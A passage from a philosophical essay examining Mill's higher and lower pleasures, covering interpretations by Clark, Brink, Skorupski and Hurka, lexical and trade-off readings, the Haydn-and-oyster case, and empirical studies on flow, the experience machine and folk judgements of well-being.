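Clark calls such capacities sensibilities, or "skilled passions". They are like senses because nobody chooses whether an advertising jingle strikes her as awful, like emotions because hearing the jingle as ugly already involves taking it to be bad, and like skills because they improve with practice. His example is Miles Davis's jazz recording "Flamenco Sketches", which at first may be no more than a pleasant noise. The pleasure leads a listener to play it again and to try other records by the same musicians. Eventually she hears how the piece works and enjoys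 things in it that she had not noticed.

On this account the competent judges are people with well-trained sensibilities. They can tell that poetry is better than push-pin much as an oil painter can tell zinc white from flake white. People usually get this training by experiencing both pleasures, but the experience sometimes fails to train them, so it is not enough to make someone a judge. The quality of a pleasure lies in the features of its object that engage a trained sensibility, especially those that train it further. For example, a reader who likes one poem by Philip Larkin can go on to the rest of the book, and then to the poets who influenced Larkin.

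Clark says what the judges detect, which Hauskeller complained that Mill had not done. His comparison with paint is less helpful, because a chemist can confirm the difference between the two whites without asking a painter, while nobody has a similar way to confirm that a poem is better than a game. The idea that better pleasures lead further is easier to apply, and it does count against Ruth's baths. But a chess player can study openings for a lifetime, so the idea separates deep pursuits from shallow ones more clearly than it separates the arts from games.

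Clark admits that he has not "exactly argued" that love and poetry are good for people. He asks instead whether we would be satisfied if our children never made deep friendships. Most parents would not be, but most would also expect a friendless child to be lonely. A hedonist can object to loneliness because it is unpleasant. A better test is a child who has no close friends and is perfectly cheerful. Many parents would probably still feel that the child was missing something, though fewer would be sure.

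### Self-development as a way to better pleasures

Brink developed his interpretation at length in *Mill's Progressive Principles* (2013). Reviewing the book for the University of Notre Dame, Skorupski agreed that the judges' preference is evidence that a pleasure is better, not what makes it better, but he thought Mill could still be a hedonist. When Skorupski says that hill-walking is part of his happiness, he means that he walks because he enjoys it, and not only for his health. Calling the walk a pleasure means that walks like it usually give pleasure. Mill can therefore call activities pleasures, as Brink observes he does, without thinking that they have any value apart from the enjoyment.

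On this reading, which we can call the access reading, developing one's potential is desirable because of "the access to more desirable forms of pleasure that it opens up". Clara's French is good for her because without it she could not enjoy finding the right English for a sentence of Flaubert's. The pleasure still lies in using the faculty, so French is not a means to it in the way a bus ticket is a means to a concert.

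Skorupski also explains how a hedonist can count quality. He says that the object of a pleasure, what it is a pleasure *in*, is a feature of the pleasure itself, just as its intensity is. Enjoying a sentence of Flaubert's is therefore a different kind of pleasure from enjoying a warm bath, even if the two are equally strong. A hedonist must judge pleasures only by what they are like as pleasures, but that can include their objects. The difficulty that Crisp and Sturgeon faced remains, since Skorupski does not show why pleasure in a sentence should be more desirable than pleasure in a warm bath. He claims only that the position is consistent, and says there are other objections to it.

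He answers Green by separating the desirable from the admirable. Mill measures how desirable things are by pleasure, but he need not measure how admirable they are in the same way. People may simply admire rationality, and they tend to want to do what they are proud of. The judges' sense of dignity could then influence their preference even if pleasure were the only desirable thing. This keeps Mill consistent, but it makes the judges less useful. If Clara prefers translating partly because she admires it, her preference no longer measures only how desirable the pleasure is.

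Mill's psychology may explain how people come to value a faculty above any one pleasure it gives. Millgram, in *Liberty, the Higher Pleasures, and Mill's Missing Science of Ethnic Jokes*, begins with Mill and his father's explanation of misers. A miser connects five dollars with the coffee, the paperback and everything else it could buy. He comes to associate the pleasure of all these things with the money itself, until he wants the money more than any of them. This is a mistake, because he can spend the five dollars only once. But some means are not used up, and Millgram argues that security under just laws is one of them, since it can protect one of a person's pleasures and still be there to protect the next.

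French is like security in this respect. Clara can read a hundred novels without using up her French, so it makes sense for her to value it above any one of them. But if she kept up her French every morning and never read, spoke or enjoyed a word of it, she would be a kind of miser, because on the access reading a faculty that gives no pleasure and never will is worth no more than money that nobody spends.

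### Excellence as the development of human nature

Perfectionists outside the study of Mill usually do not begin with anyone's preference. Hurka's (2021) encyclopedia article *Perfectionism* describes a broad version that simply lists goods such as knowledge, virtue, aesthetic appreciation and the achievement of difficult goals. On a narrower version, these are good because they develop human nature to a high degree. Hurka defended the narrower version in his 1993 book, also called *Perfectionism*. According to *Consequentialist Perfectionism* (Haji, 2010), the book's fundamental principle is that everyone should promote the greatest development of the nature of all human beings.

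Hurka defines human nature as the properties that are essential to humans and that they have as living things. An essential property is one that nobody could lack and still be human. Taking up space is essential to humans, but stones take up space too, so humans don't have that property as living things and it is not part of the nature Hurka wants people to develop. Another proposal defines human nature as the capacities only humans have. Guy Fletcher points out that there may be no such capacities, in which case there would be no human nature to develop.

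von Kriegstein, in *Perfection and Success*, reconstructs how Hurka gets from this to the value of knowledge. With the steps spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. It is good to develop and exercise the capacities central to human nature.
2. The capacity to reason about what is true is one of them.
3. A person exercises this capacity to a high degree when she has many true and justified beliefs that are related in complex ways.
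4. So knowledge is good.

A translator of novels does well by this standard. She has to know two languages, the habits of two societies and how hundreds of details in a book depend on one another. Ruth does worse, because her days require little reasoning.

Step 1 is the weak point, because the fact that a capacity belongs to human nature does not seem to be a reason to value it. Critics have long complained that human nature includes capacities nobody thinks worth developing. A perfectionist can adjust his account of human nature to exclude these, but if he keeps adjusting it until it yields the goods he already believed in, human nature no longer explains why they are good. Von Kriegstein cites Dale Dorsey's remark that no theory of human nature, however convincing, would make us change our considered judgements about well-being. That seems right about knowledge. If biologists found that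 reasoning was not essential to being human, few teachers would think reasoning less worthwhile.

von Kriegstein adds that the theory struggles even with its favourite examples. A careful scholar may reach a false conclusion because the evidence happens to be misleading. She has exercised her reason as well as a luckier colleague has, but she lacks the knowledge. Similarly, if Clara spends two years on a translation and a fire destroys the only copy, she has used her powers just as fully as if it had reached the shops. She and most other judges would surely prefer the two years that ended in a book. What they value is therefore not only the exercise of their faculties, and their preference fits Hurka's principle less closely than it first seems to.

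In *Problems for Perfectionism*, Bradford (2016) calls the lack of a justification for step 1 the "deep problem". She defends perfectionism by arguing that every theory of well-being faces a similar puzzle. Hedonists, for example, have trouble saying why pleasure should matter. This may excuse the perfectionist, but it gives hedonists no new reason to change theories. In *Explanatory perfectionism*, Prinzing suggests that human nature explains why pleasure, or something else, makes things good for people. A perfectionist of this kind need not reject hedonism, but also need not conclude that exercising the faculties is good in itself.

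The notes to Bradford's article discuss a case very like Ruth's. In Daniel Haybron's example, Angela is a diplomat who must choose between a well-earned retirement and a demanding new job. A perfectionist seems committed to saying that she should take the job. Antti Kauppinen resists this by counting the past exercise of capacities as well as the present and future. On one of his proposals, a life is better if each capacity is exercised at some stage, and retirement may be the time for the social and emotional ones. Ruth's twenty years of translating would then count in her favour, and her evenings with the neighbours might be worth more than another novel. Bradford replies that, on this proposal, a life would presumably also be better for exercising the capacities for pain and sadness.

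Hurka (2014), in *On Normative Ethics*, still thinks that knowledge and achievement are good, but he would now value them on their own instead of deriving them from human nature. He has come to distrust attempts to justify a value by something more fundamental, because he thinks they usually either fail to produce the intended conclusion or assume it. The bridge argument is such an attempt, since it tries to justify the exercise of human faculties by appealing to what people prefer.

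Hurka also avoids the expressions "well-being" and "good for", as von Kriegstein notes. Hurka thinks the development of human nature is simply good, no matter whose it is. A welfarist would have to give up welfarism to accept that, but could accept Brink's view that Clara's life goes better *for Clara* because she uses her powers.

### Three versions of the bridge argument

von Kriegstein thinks perfectionists need a direct reason for their basic principle. The testimony of people who know both lives might look like one, but what it can support depends on how their preference is related to the value of the life they prefer.

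| | Constitutive | Evidential | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What follows from the judges' preference | The active life is better because they prefer it | Exercising the faculties is itself part of a good life | Developing the faculties is good because it makes better pleasures possible |
| What the judges must be able to do | Know both lives | Know both lives and recognise worth reliably | Know both pleasures and tell which is more desirable as a pleasure |
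| If qualified people come to prefer the passive life | The passive life becomes better | The active life may still be better, but the evidence for it is weaker | The case for developing the faculties weakens |
| If an equally good pleasure requires no faculty | The active life is better only if the judges still prefer it | The active life is still better | That pleasure gives no reason to develop the faculty |
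| Whether the premises stay welfarist | Yes | Only if the exercise is good for the person herself | Yes |

The constitutive version keeps a welfarist premise throughout because it appeals only to what people would want for their own lives. The judges don't have to be perceptive or have reasons for their preferences. The version also doesn't depend on pleasure. If a pill gave Clara as much enjoyment as translating does, and people who had tried both still wanted to translate, translating would be better.

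If the argument rests on what competent judges prefer, its conclusion holds only as long as they keep that preference. Millgram points out that Mill wanted the higher pleasures to remain higher in the improved society that utilitarians hoped to create. But in his *System of Logic*, Mill himself warns against assuming that an observed regularity holds outside the conditions in which it was observed. A record of what Victorian readers preferred would therefore not satisfy him. He would need a psychological explanation of why people in quite different circumstances would go on preferring the same things. Making today's judges the permanent standard would avoid the problem, but people in two hundred years would then have to live by tastes that none of them shared.

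Some changes in taste look like damage. Millgram imagines an environment in which liberty always comes with electric shocks. People there would presumably stop wanting liberty. We are inclined to ignore that preference, but a constitutive theorist cannot do so on the ground that liberty is really good, because on this theory the preference is supposed to determine whether liberty is good.

On the evidential version, as Brink and Clark understand it, the judges recognise worth that the active life has anyway. This gives perfectionists the conclusion they want, since it holds despite both the pill and a change of fashion. If everyone came to prefer lying in the bath, Clark could say that their sensibilities had withered. But he should not say so too quickly, because anyone who treats the judges' agreement as evidence for the active life has to treat dissent by equally good judges as evidence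 against it. Otherwise, the judges' preference adds no support to the belief he already held.

This version drops the original first premise, that a person's good depends on what she would enjoy or prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) explains that the value of perfectionist goods does not depend on people desiring or enjoying them. On Brink's reading, Mill is still a welfarist, because the exercise of Clara's powers is good for her. But a hedonist would have to abandon hedonism to reach the argument's conclusion. If the judges recognise only that Clara's life is more admirable, or that she is a finer specimen of humanity, the argument is no longer welfarist either.

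The access version also treats the judges' preference as evidence, but only of how desirable a pleasure is. It is welfarist throughout, and even a hedonist can accept it. The judges have to set aside admiration as well as duty, which makes their task harder than Mill suggested. The reason for developing the faculties weakens if people who can still enjoy both kinds of pleasure come to prefer the passive kind, but not if people prefer it because nobody taught them anything else and they never had access to the alternative.

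The pill is a more serious threat here. It could not give the pleasure of understanding Flaubert to someone who does not understand him, but it might give some other pleasure that judges found just as desirable. Someone with a lifetime's supply would then have no reason to learn French for the sake of better pleasures, though she might still need it for work or friendship.

Even without such a pill, the access version gives Ruth little reason to go back, since she had access to these pleasures for twenty years and decided that she could do without them. To persuade her, someone would have to show that she would enjoy foreign novels enough to justify the months of dull practice it would take to read them again.

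## How much lower pleasure could outweigh a higher one

Whether Ruth should spend months relearning French depends partly on how much better an evening reading Flaubert is than an evening in the bath. If it is only slightly better, a few weeks of dull practice could cancel the gain. If no number of baths could match it, almost any amount of practice is worthwhile, provided she would enjoy the novels at the end.

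The size of the difference in quality also determines how much time a person has reason to spend using her higher faculties. Suppose Clara has six free hours. Each hour in the bath is worth 7 to her. Translating gives her pleasure of intensity 6 in the first hour, 5 in the second and so on down to 1 in the sixth, because she gets tired. As before, we multiply intensity by quality. If translating is no better in quality than bathing, she should spend all six hours in the bath. If it is twice as good, the first three hours of translating are worth 12, 10 and 8, but the fourth is worth only 6, so she should stop after three. If it is ten times as good, even the sixth hour is worth more than an hour in the bath, and she should translate for all six hours. A welfarist who knows only that translating is the better pleasure therefore doesn't know whether to favour constant use of the faculties,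 occasional use, or merely keeping them in working order.

### Lexical, bounded and trade-off readings

Commentators have read Mill in three ways on this point. Let *h* be an amount of a higher pleasure and *l* an amount of a lower one.

- **Lexical:** *h* is better than *l* for every *h* above zero and every finite *l*.
- **Bounded:** *h* is better than *l* for every *h* above zero and every *l* up to the most that a human being could experience.
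- **Trade-off:** quality and quantity both count, so for any given *h* there is ordinarily some *l* large enough to be better.

Riley (2009), in *Millian Qualitative Superiorities and Utilitarianism, Part II*, defends the lexical reading. He holds that even a bit of the higher pleasure is more pleasant than any finite quantity of the lower, so a reasonable hedonist never trades the higher for the lower. He means that adding more of the lower pleasure never closes the gap, not that the bit equals an infinite amount of it, which nobody could experience. In support, he cites Mill's claim in *Utilitarianism* that the feelings attached to justice are so much more intense than those attached to ordinary usefulness that the difference in degree becomes one in kind, with an "apparent infinity".

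Schmidt-Petri, in *On an Interpretation of Mill's Qualitative Utilitarianism*, replies that the passages Riley quotes do not support his view when read in context. Beaumont mentions an 1865 letter in which Mill calls reading Plato under the mulberry trees at Avignon "infinitely pleasanter" than listening to speeches in the House of Commons. But people talk this way about holidays, and Beaumont allows that Mill may have been exaggerating.

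Mill's phrase "which their nature is capable of" fits the bounded reading better, since a person can enjoy only a limited amount of a lower pleasure, such as bathing, in one lifetime. Beaumont argues that the passage containing the phrase cannot by itself establish the lexical reading, though he leaves open whether Mill's other writings do.

The bounded reading requires very large differences in quality. Someone who is awake for sixteen hours a day for eighty years has about 467,000 waking hours. For one hour of translating to outweigh a lifetime of equally intense bathing, it must be more than 467,000 times as good in quality. For one minute, the figure is 28 million, and no finite figure is high enough for every fraction of a second, however short. Anyone who puts both pleasures on one scale must therefore specify the smallest amount of the higher pleasure. Beaumont suggests that a person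 might need a day, a week or longer to experience a human way of life at all. If the minimum is a week, a figure of about 4,200 is enough.

Saunders defends the trade-off reading. He compares the lexical ranking to a football league in which goal difference separates teams only when they are level on points, and he thinks people rarely choose this way. For example, his wine drinker will take a whole bottle over a thimbleful of a slightly better wine. He allows that a few differences in quality might be too large for any humanly possible quantity to make up, but denies that all of them are.

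### Haydn and the oyster

In the *Philebus*, Protarchus rejected the life of an oyster without asking how long it would last. In a thought experiment in his *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism*, Crisp makes length the main reason to choose such a life. You are a soul in heaven waiting to be born, and an angel offers you the life of either the composer Joseph Haydn or an oyster. Haydn will be successful, cheerful and popular, and will die at seventy-seven. The oyster will feel only a mild sensual pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's as long as you like.

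Suppose that Haydn's life contains 10 units of pleasure a year, for a total of 770, and the oyster's contains 0.01 a year. If only quantity counts, the oyster's life becomes as good as Haydn's after 77,000 years and better after that. If the quality of Haydn's pleasures makes them count a hundredfold, the oyster needs 7.7 million years to match him. On the lexical reading, the oyster's life never becomes as good. On the bounded reading, Mill has no answer to the angel, because he compares only amounts of pleasure that a human being could experience. A person who spent a century in the oyster's condition would accumulate one unit, so for human beings Haydn's life is far better even on Bentham's measure.

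Crisp thinks that many people would choose Haydn's life over the oyster's however long the oyster lived, and that Mill can agree with them only by accepting a discontinuity, a point beyond which more of one pleasure cannot make up for the loss of another. A difference in quality is not enough because, as Crisp notes, someone could hold that Haydn's life is many thousand times as good as the oyster's, and a long enough oyster life would still overtake it. Saunders says that his trade-off reading deals with the case because a drinker may rationally prefer a smaller glass of better wine. But if quality and quantity trade at a fixed rate, a big enough glass of the worse wine would be preferable, and a long enough oyster life would likewise be better than Haydn's.

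Comparing average pleasure per year would avoid this result, but Saunders points out that it creates a worse one. We would then have to prefer one second as Haydn to a hundred years as a composer almost as gifted.

It is not clear how much the preference for Haydn's life proves. Nobody can reliably imagine 7.7 million years, and people who try probably picture themselves getting bored, whereas Crisp stipulates that the oyster enjoys its ten-millionth bask as much as its first. People may also choose Haydn's life because he wrote wonderful music and influenced the development of the symphony, in which case they are valuing achievement, not the quality of his pleasures. A fairer test would offer the life of a man who enjoyed music as much as Haydn did but left nothing behind, and the choice would then probably be harder.

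A discontinuity also has to begin somewhere. Saunders ranks chess above draughts and draughts above push-pin, and we could add many games in between. If chess is lexically superior to push-pin, a small change in the game seems bound to make an unlimited difference to its value somewhere along the series, which Crisp calls a puzzle.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Millian Superiorities*, show that the puzzle is partly an illusion. Suppose that the first hour of chess is worth 10, the first hour of draughts 6 and the first hour of push-pin 4, and that each further hour of a game is worth half as much as the hour before. The total for push-pin then never reaches 8, so one hour of chess is worth more than any amount of push-pin. Yet three hours of draughts (10.5) are worth more than one hour of chess, and three hours of push-pin (7) are worth more than one hour of draughts, so neither step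 is lexical.

A weaker jump remains. Two hours of chess (15) are better than any amount of draughts, and two hours of draughts (9) are better than any amount of push-pin. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that if the two ends of such a series differ radically in value, then at some step *enough* of one thing must be better than any amount of the next. My numbers also work only because each further hour adds less value. A hedonist who thinks that equal enjoyments are equally good cannot say that the oyster's later hours add less than its earlier ones.

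### The austerity objection

A lexical ranking would affect how people spend an ordinary evening, not just remote choices like whether to live as an oyster. In another of Crisp's examples, someone chooses at six o'clock between reading Hegel and having a gin and tonic. If any amount of philosophy is better than any amount of gin, he should go on reading for as long as he can enjoy it properly. He may have the drink only when he is too tired for philosophy, or if it will help him read better afterwards.

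A lexical ranking allows Clara to eat and rest only as a means to more translating, which she cannot do if she is hungry. If a tablet could replace dinner and give her ten more minutes at her desk, she should take it and skip the meal. Saunders adds that the ranking would apply beyond bodily pleasures. If philosophy is higher than poetry, she should give up poetry too. That would be strange advice from Mill, who in *On Liberty* wanted people to try many different ways of living.

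The bounded reading leads to the same advice. On this reading, a little of the higher pleasure is better than any amount of the lower that a person could have, and Clara's dinners all fall within that limit. Dinner can be a better way for her to spend the hour than work only on the trade-off reading, and only if the difference in quality is moderate. When translating was ten times as good as bathing, she had to work for all six hours.

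Crisp would choose reading all of Jane Austen over any amount of mild pleasure from a gentle massage. But he thinks it rational to give up *Northanger Abbey* and keep her other novels in return for a huge and varied amount of lower pleasure. If that is right, it is a mistake to rank single pleasures lexically, with each higher pleasure above any amount of lower pleasure.

One way to soften the ranking is to let people secure a certain amount of comfort before they prefer any amount of the higher pleasure to more comfort. Crisp finds this hard to justify. If a little philosophy is worth more than any amount of comfort, he sees no reason to exempt the comfort a person already has.

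### Ranking ways of life

Crisp himself replies that Mill was mostly ranking whole lives, and he finds it plausible that a human life is better than a pig's, however long and intense the pig's enjoyments are. Beaumont also takes Mill to be ranking ways of life, and adds that within one way of life, the pleasures of a book and a dessert may differ only in quantity. Someone who has read for four hours and had no dinner can choose dinner over more reading and still think Socrates's way of life is better.

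The text supports this reply well. Mill describes a happy life as one of "many and various pleasures, with a decided predominance of the active over the ...". A person who lived this way would use her faculties a good deal but would also rest.

If we accept this reply, the judges' verdict no longer helps us much in comparing the sisters. If "a human way of life" is a broad category, Ruth and Clara both have one, so the verdict against the pig's life gives us no reason to think Ruth's life is worse than Clara's. We could instead use narrower categories, so that a translator's life and a life of comfort belong to different ones. But if the difference between them is then as large as Mill's stricter criterion requires, a week of Clara's life is worth more than the whole of Ruth's, which is hard to believe. It is better to say that Clara's way of life may be moderately better than Ruth's, and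 that Ruth's better sleep could make up for the difference.

The lexical and bounded readings also have different implications when we add up the pleasures of different people. Beaumont points out that Mill ranks an educated person above an ignoramus as well as a human being above a pig. On the lexical reading, the smallest amount of the educated person's characteristic pleasure would be worth more than any number of contented but ignorant lives. The bounded reading does not commit Mill to this conclusion, because it compares that pleasure with only one such life.

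A government that applied the lexical ranking directly would have to build a library for one reader before it built baths for a city. Riley avoids this by putting justice near the top of the hierarchy. On his interpretation, the feeling of security that equal rights give people is itself a higher pleasure, and only certain aesthetic and spiritual pleasures may rank above it. In *Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem*, Riley (2024) uses the doctrine to explain how a utilitarian can give liberty absolute protection. Ranking security this high makes a lexical ranking much more attractive in politics, where many people already think that no amount of amusement for the majority justifies violating someone's rights. It supports the bridge argument less, because Ruth, who doesn't read, can enjoy the security of her rights as fully as Clara does.

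### Keeping a capacity and exercising it

Davies, in *Rethinking ‘Higher’ and ‘Lower’ Pleasures*, proposes a version of Mill's claim that avoids the austerity objection. He imagines choosing between an evening out with friends and an evening at home with a takeaway and whatever is on television. He counts the evening out as a higher pleasure, although it need not be highbrow. A competent judge may sometimes stay at home, but Davies thinks no amount of bodily pleasure could justify losing the *capacity* for mental pleasure altogether.

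This view is much closer to how sensible people live than the lexical ranking. It also fits Mill's comparison of a human being with a pig, since the two differ in what they can enjoy. And it allows for the people Gibbs described, who are glad to use their higher faculties now and then but do not want to devote their lives to them.

However, Davies thinks the same is true in reverse. He imagines a robot with a rich mental life and no bodily pleasures, and says that no amount of mental pleasure would persuade him to give up bodily pleasure entirely. Hauskeller says much the same about books and sex. But if neither kind of pleasure can replace the other, the mental kind is not higher in any sense that Mill would recognise. A welfarist would have the same reason to protect people's enjoyment of food as their enjoyment of thought. The bridge argument can still succeed, since it requires only that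 using the higher faculties is part of a good life, not the best part.

A hedonist has a harder time explaining why a capacity should be valued apart from its use. Suppose Clara will never again read, talk or think about anything that interests her. If an illness then destroyed her ability to enjoy these things, she would lose no pleasure. So a hedonist must value the capacity for the pleasures it will give her. But Davies allows bodily pleasure to outweigh some of these pleasures on a particular evening, and losing the capacity just means losing all the pleasures it would still have given her.

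The weaker kind of superiority described by Arrhenius and Rabinowicz makes these claims consistent. Enough mental pleasure could be better than any amount of bodily pleasure, even though a single evening of it is not. But this also makes Davies's conclusion more demanding. If what matters is having enough mental pleasure over a lifetime, a person who keeps the capacity for it but hardly ever uses it has missed nearly as much as one who has lost it. A hedonist who accepts Davies's claim therefore has reason to favour using the capacity a fair amount, not only preserving it.

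Davies also considers the suspicion that people reject "any amount" of bodily pleasure only because they cannot grasp how large an amount could be. He answers that even if some enormous quantity would be worth the sacrifice, perhaps nobody will ever be able to offer it. This is a good answer for practical purposes, because anyone who offers Ruth comfort in exchange for her mind can offer only a few decades of it, not the millions of years that the angel can promise.

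Nobody has made Ruth that offer. She has lost her pleasure in foreign novels, but she still makes plans and talks with her neighbours, which are also higher pleasures by Davies's generous standard. His principle forbids giving up mental pleasure as a whole, but not giving up a particular form of it, as almost everyone does. If a doctor gave up the violin at twenty to study medicine, Mill would not regret it on her behalf.

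The principle is more useful as a warning about the gradual loss Beaumont described, in which a person gives up a way of life one evening at a time. To avoid this, she has to set aside some time for harder pleasures, even on nights when an easier one would be better. How much time she needs depends on how fast the ability fades. Clara could take a very long break from French at little risk if she could recover it in a fortnight after ten years, but she would need to keep reading it regularly if it would be gone in two.

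## What people choose, and whether unused abilities fade

How quickly Clara's French would fade and whether competent judges prefer the active life are both questions of fact. Mill had little evidence beyond his own observation for that preference, or for his claim that the capacity for nobler feelings, which he called "a very tender plant", dies from disuse. Researchers have since gathered evidence on both, mostly while studying other questions.

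### Evening choices and lasting preferences

Hauskeller thinks that opera-lovers sometimes choose sex over Mozart, depending on how long they have gone without each, whether they have already paid for the ticket and whether they will get another chance. Good books are nearly always available, so people who consistently preferred intellectual pleasures would hardly ever have sex. Hauskeller is "quite sure" that most people would choose unlimited sexual pleasure over Mozart, though he offers no more evidence for this than Mill offered for the opposite.

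Schaupp (2013), in *Books before Chocolate?*, argues more cautiously that Mill treats the judges' preference as an empirical matter, but the evidence he appeals to is inconclusive. In an example she takes from Anderson, most readers would probably refuse to give up either books or chocolate for any amount of the other.

Saunders replies that such choices are compatible with what Mill said. Enjoyment usually declines as an activity goes on. After three hours of poetry, a reader may get much more pleasure from a slice of chocolate cake than from a fourth hour. She can sensibly choose the cake and still think poetry is the better pleasure. Saunders also denies that sex is plainly a lower pleasure. Sex in a long and loving relationship may involve feelings that a one-night stand does not, just as one drinker savours a sparkling wine and another only likes the bubbles.

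This protects Mill from the opera example, but it also means he can't use someone's choice of poetry over cake on a given evening to show that poetry is the better pleasure. And if we reclassified a pleasure as higher once we noticed how much people value it, the claim that judges prefer higher pleasures would be true by definition. To keep it a factual claim, we would have to decide how far each activity uses intellect, imagination and feeling before asking anyone what they prefer.

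### Absorbed at work, wishing for leisure

In *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989) collected reports from 78 adult workers at random moments over a week and compared how they felt with what they wanted. They counted a person as in "flow" when she faced a high level of challenge and was using a high level of skill. Almost every measure of how good the moment was depended more on whether the person was in flow than on whether she was at work or at leisure. The great majority of flow moments came at work.

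Even so, Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre found that people were more motivated in leisure than at work, whatever the quality of the experience. According to Shortform's *The Paradox Jobs Pose to Flow*, they measured motivation by asking whether people would rather be doing something else. People were more likely to say yes at work, even when they were in flow, while at leisure they were content to continue even when they were not in flow. Managers were apathetic less often than manual workers at work (11 per cent against 23), but more often in their free time (61 per cent against 46).

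These results separate what people enjoy from what they prefer, which Mill thought went together. The workers felt best when using their abilities, as Rawls's Aristotelian Principle would lead us to expect, but they wished to be relaxing, so when they did best depends on whether we go by their feelings or their wishes. Mill could answer that a passing wish during the working day is not a calm preference between two ways of life. He could add that people resent work because they have to be there. If his judges must set aside any feeling of obligation to choose an activity, they should presumably also set aside resentment at being obliged to do it.

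That is a reasonable defence, but anyone who accepts it must also accept that what people say they want can be a poor guide to what is best for them, even when they know both options well. The study was also small, and nobody in it was choosing between whole lives. Flow is also different from using the higher faculties, since a player can be in flow at push-pin if she and her opponent are both good at it.

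### The pull of a familiar life

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she wanted. She would believe she was writing a great poem, or loving someone who loved her in return, without realising that the machine was producing the experience. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in. The offer resembles the exchanges that Mill thought nobody would accept, and for decades many philosophers thought that people's refusal refuted hedonism.

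Most people refuse to enter the experience machine when asked in roughly Nozick's words. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the question to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality. But they might have been showing status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine and could leave it.

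The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that the share choosing reality then fell to 13 per cent. Weijers explains that this figure comes from three of the 24 students who answered De Brigard's "negative" version, in which their real life was in a prison. Anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison, so a fairer comparison is the version in which students learned only that life outside was nothing like the life they had known. In that version, 59 per cent chose to stay in the machine. When Basil Smith put a similar question to a more varied group in two countries, 71 per cent chose to stay.

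De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still explains the refusals by status quo bias and risk aversion. Smith's more charitable explanation, described in *Experience machine experiments*, is that people may want to keep the relationships they already have, which can be a rational reason for staying where they are.

Weijers tried to remove the bias towards a familiar life by asking about a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there. Only 45 per cent thought Boris should choose reality, about 40 percentage points below the figure for Nozick's own question. The bias accounts for only part of that gap. Dividing Boris's past between the machine and reality made a difference of about 12 points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself made another 12, and removing distracting details from the story made 16.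 The participants were all university students and each answered only one version, so these figures compare small groups and don't show that anyone changed their mind.

Löhr, in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found evidence that philosophers are not immune to such biases, though Plato would have expected them to do better. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople seemed to have misimagined the case. Some philosophers, for example, said they could not abandon a husband and son, although Nozick had asked readers to set other people's needs aside.

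People are also more willing to accept artificial pleasure when it does not cut them off from the world. Hindriks and Douven found that 29 per cent of their participants would enter an experience machine but 53 per cent would take an experience pill, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Ruth's comforts are more like the pill, since she still has a real garden and real neighbours.

None of the people in these experiments had ever used such a machine, so none was a competent judge of it. The choice is also mainly between reality and illusion, since a person in the machine could enjoy what felt like composing a symphony. The experiments matter for Mill's test because they revealed a bias toward the life one already has. If Clara refuses to retire and Ruth refuses to go back to work, each may simply be showing this bias. It would be better to ask translators at the end of a long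 leave, when staying comfortable is the familiar option. If most still wanted to go back, their preference would run against the bias and be much better evidence for Mill.

### How other people rate a life

In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues gave each of 1,253 people recruited online a short account of an invented man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a footballer. Each account set one of three things at a low, neutral or high level: how he felt, how much he achieved, or whether he had wanted that career. People then rated how well Richard's life went for him, from 1 to 7.

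| What varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard's feelings | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| His achievements | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| Whether he had wanted the career | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

All three mattered, feelings most, but nearly all of the advantage of feelings comes from the first column, because people thought a sad life much worse than one that was neither happy nor sad. Between the neutral and high levels, better feelings added about 0.9 of a point, greater achievement 0.8 and having wanted the career 1.0. Bronsteen and colleagues suggest that happiness may affect people's ratings most when there is little of it. If so, the ratings are less informative about Ruth and Clara, neither of whom is miserable.

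A second study, with 1,128 participants, compared happiness with the other goods. In one version of a story, Jenny teaches ballet in a small town and goes bowling with her friends. She is happy, but always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. In another version, she has the fame, the flat in Paris and the celebrity parties, but feels bad from morning to night. Across the careers in the study, happy characters who lacked what they wanted scored 5.57, while unhappy characters who had it scored 3.71. Happy characters who had achieved little scored 5.02, compared with 3.89 for unhappy characters who had achieved a lot.

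This is weaker evidence for Ruth than it first appears. The researchers acknowledge that they could not make sure the happy characters were as happy as the successful ones were successful. Achievement in these stories also mostly means fame and professional success, which Mill never listed among the higher faculties. Jenny uses her skill as a dancer in both of her lives, and may well use more imagination in teaching children than in impressing celebrities. To test Mill's claim, the stories would have to compare a contented person who does little with an equally contented one who does a lot.

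Philosophers' opinions are very different from other people's. In a survey that Bronsteen and colleagues cite, 13 per cent of philosophers accepted hedonism, 19 per cent a desire theory and 53 per cent an objective list theory. Philosophers may have seen something that other people miss, or their training may have taught them to distrust pleasure. People who already distrust pleasure may also be more likely to become philosophers. We would need to know which explanation is right before appointing philosophers as judges.

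Reuter, Messerli and Barlassina (2022), in *Not More than a Feeling*, invented a character who resembles Mill's dissatisfied Socrates. John is a theoretical physicist who spends four years trying to prove hypotheses about space-time without finding any solutions. He is dissatisfied with his life, but he feels good almost every day because he enjoys working on the problems. In their first study, with 241 people, readers tended to judge him happy. In the second, with 402, they gave characters like John an average of 5.14 out of 7 for happiness, compared with 3.23 for characters who were satisfied with life but felt bad most of the time.

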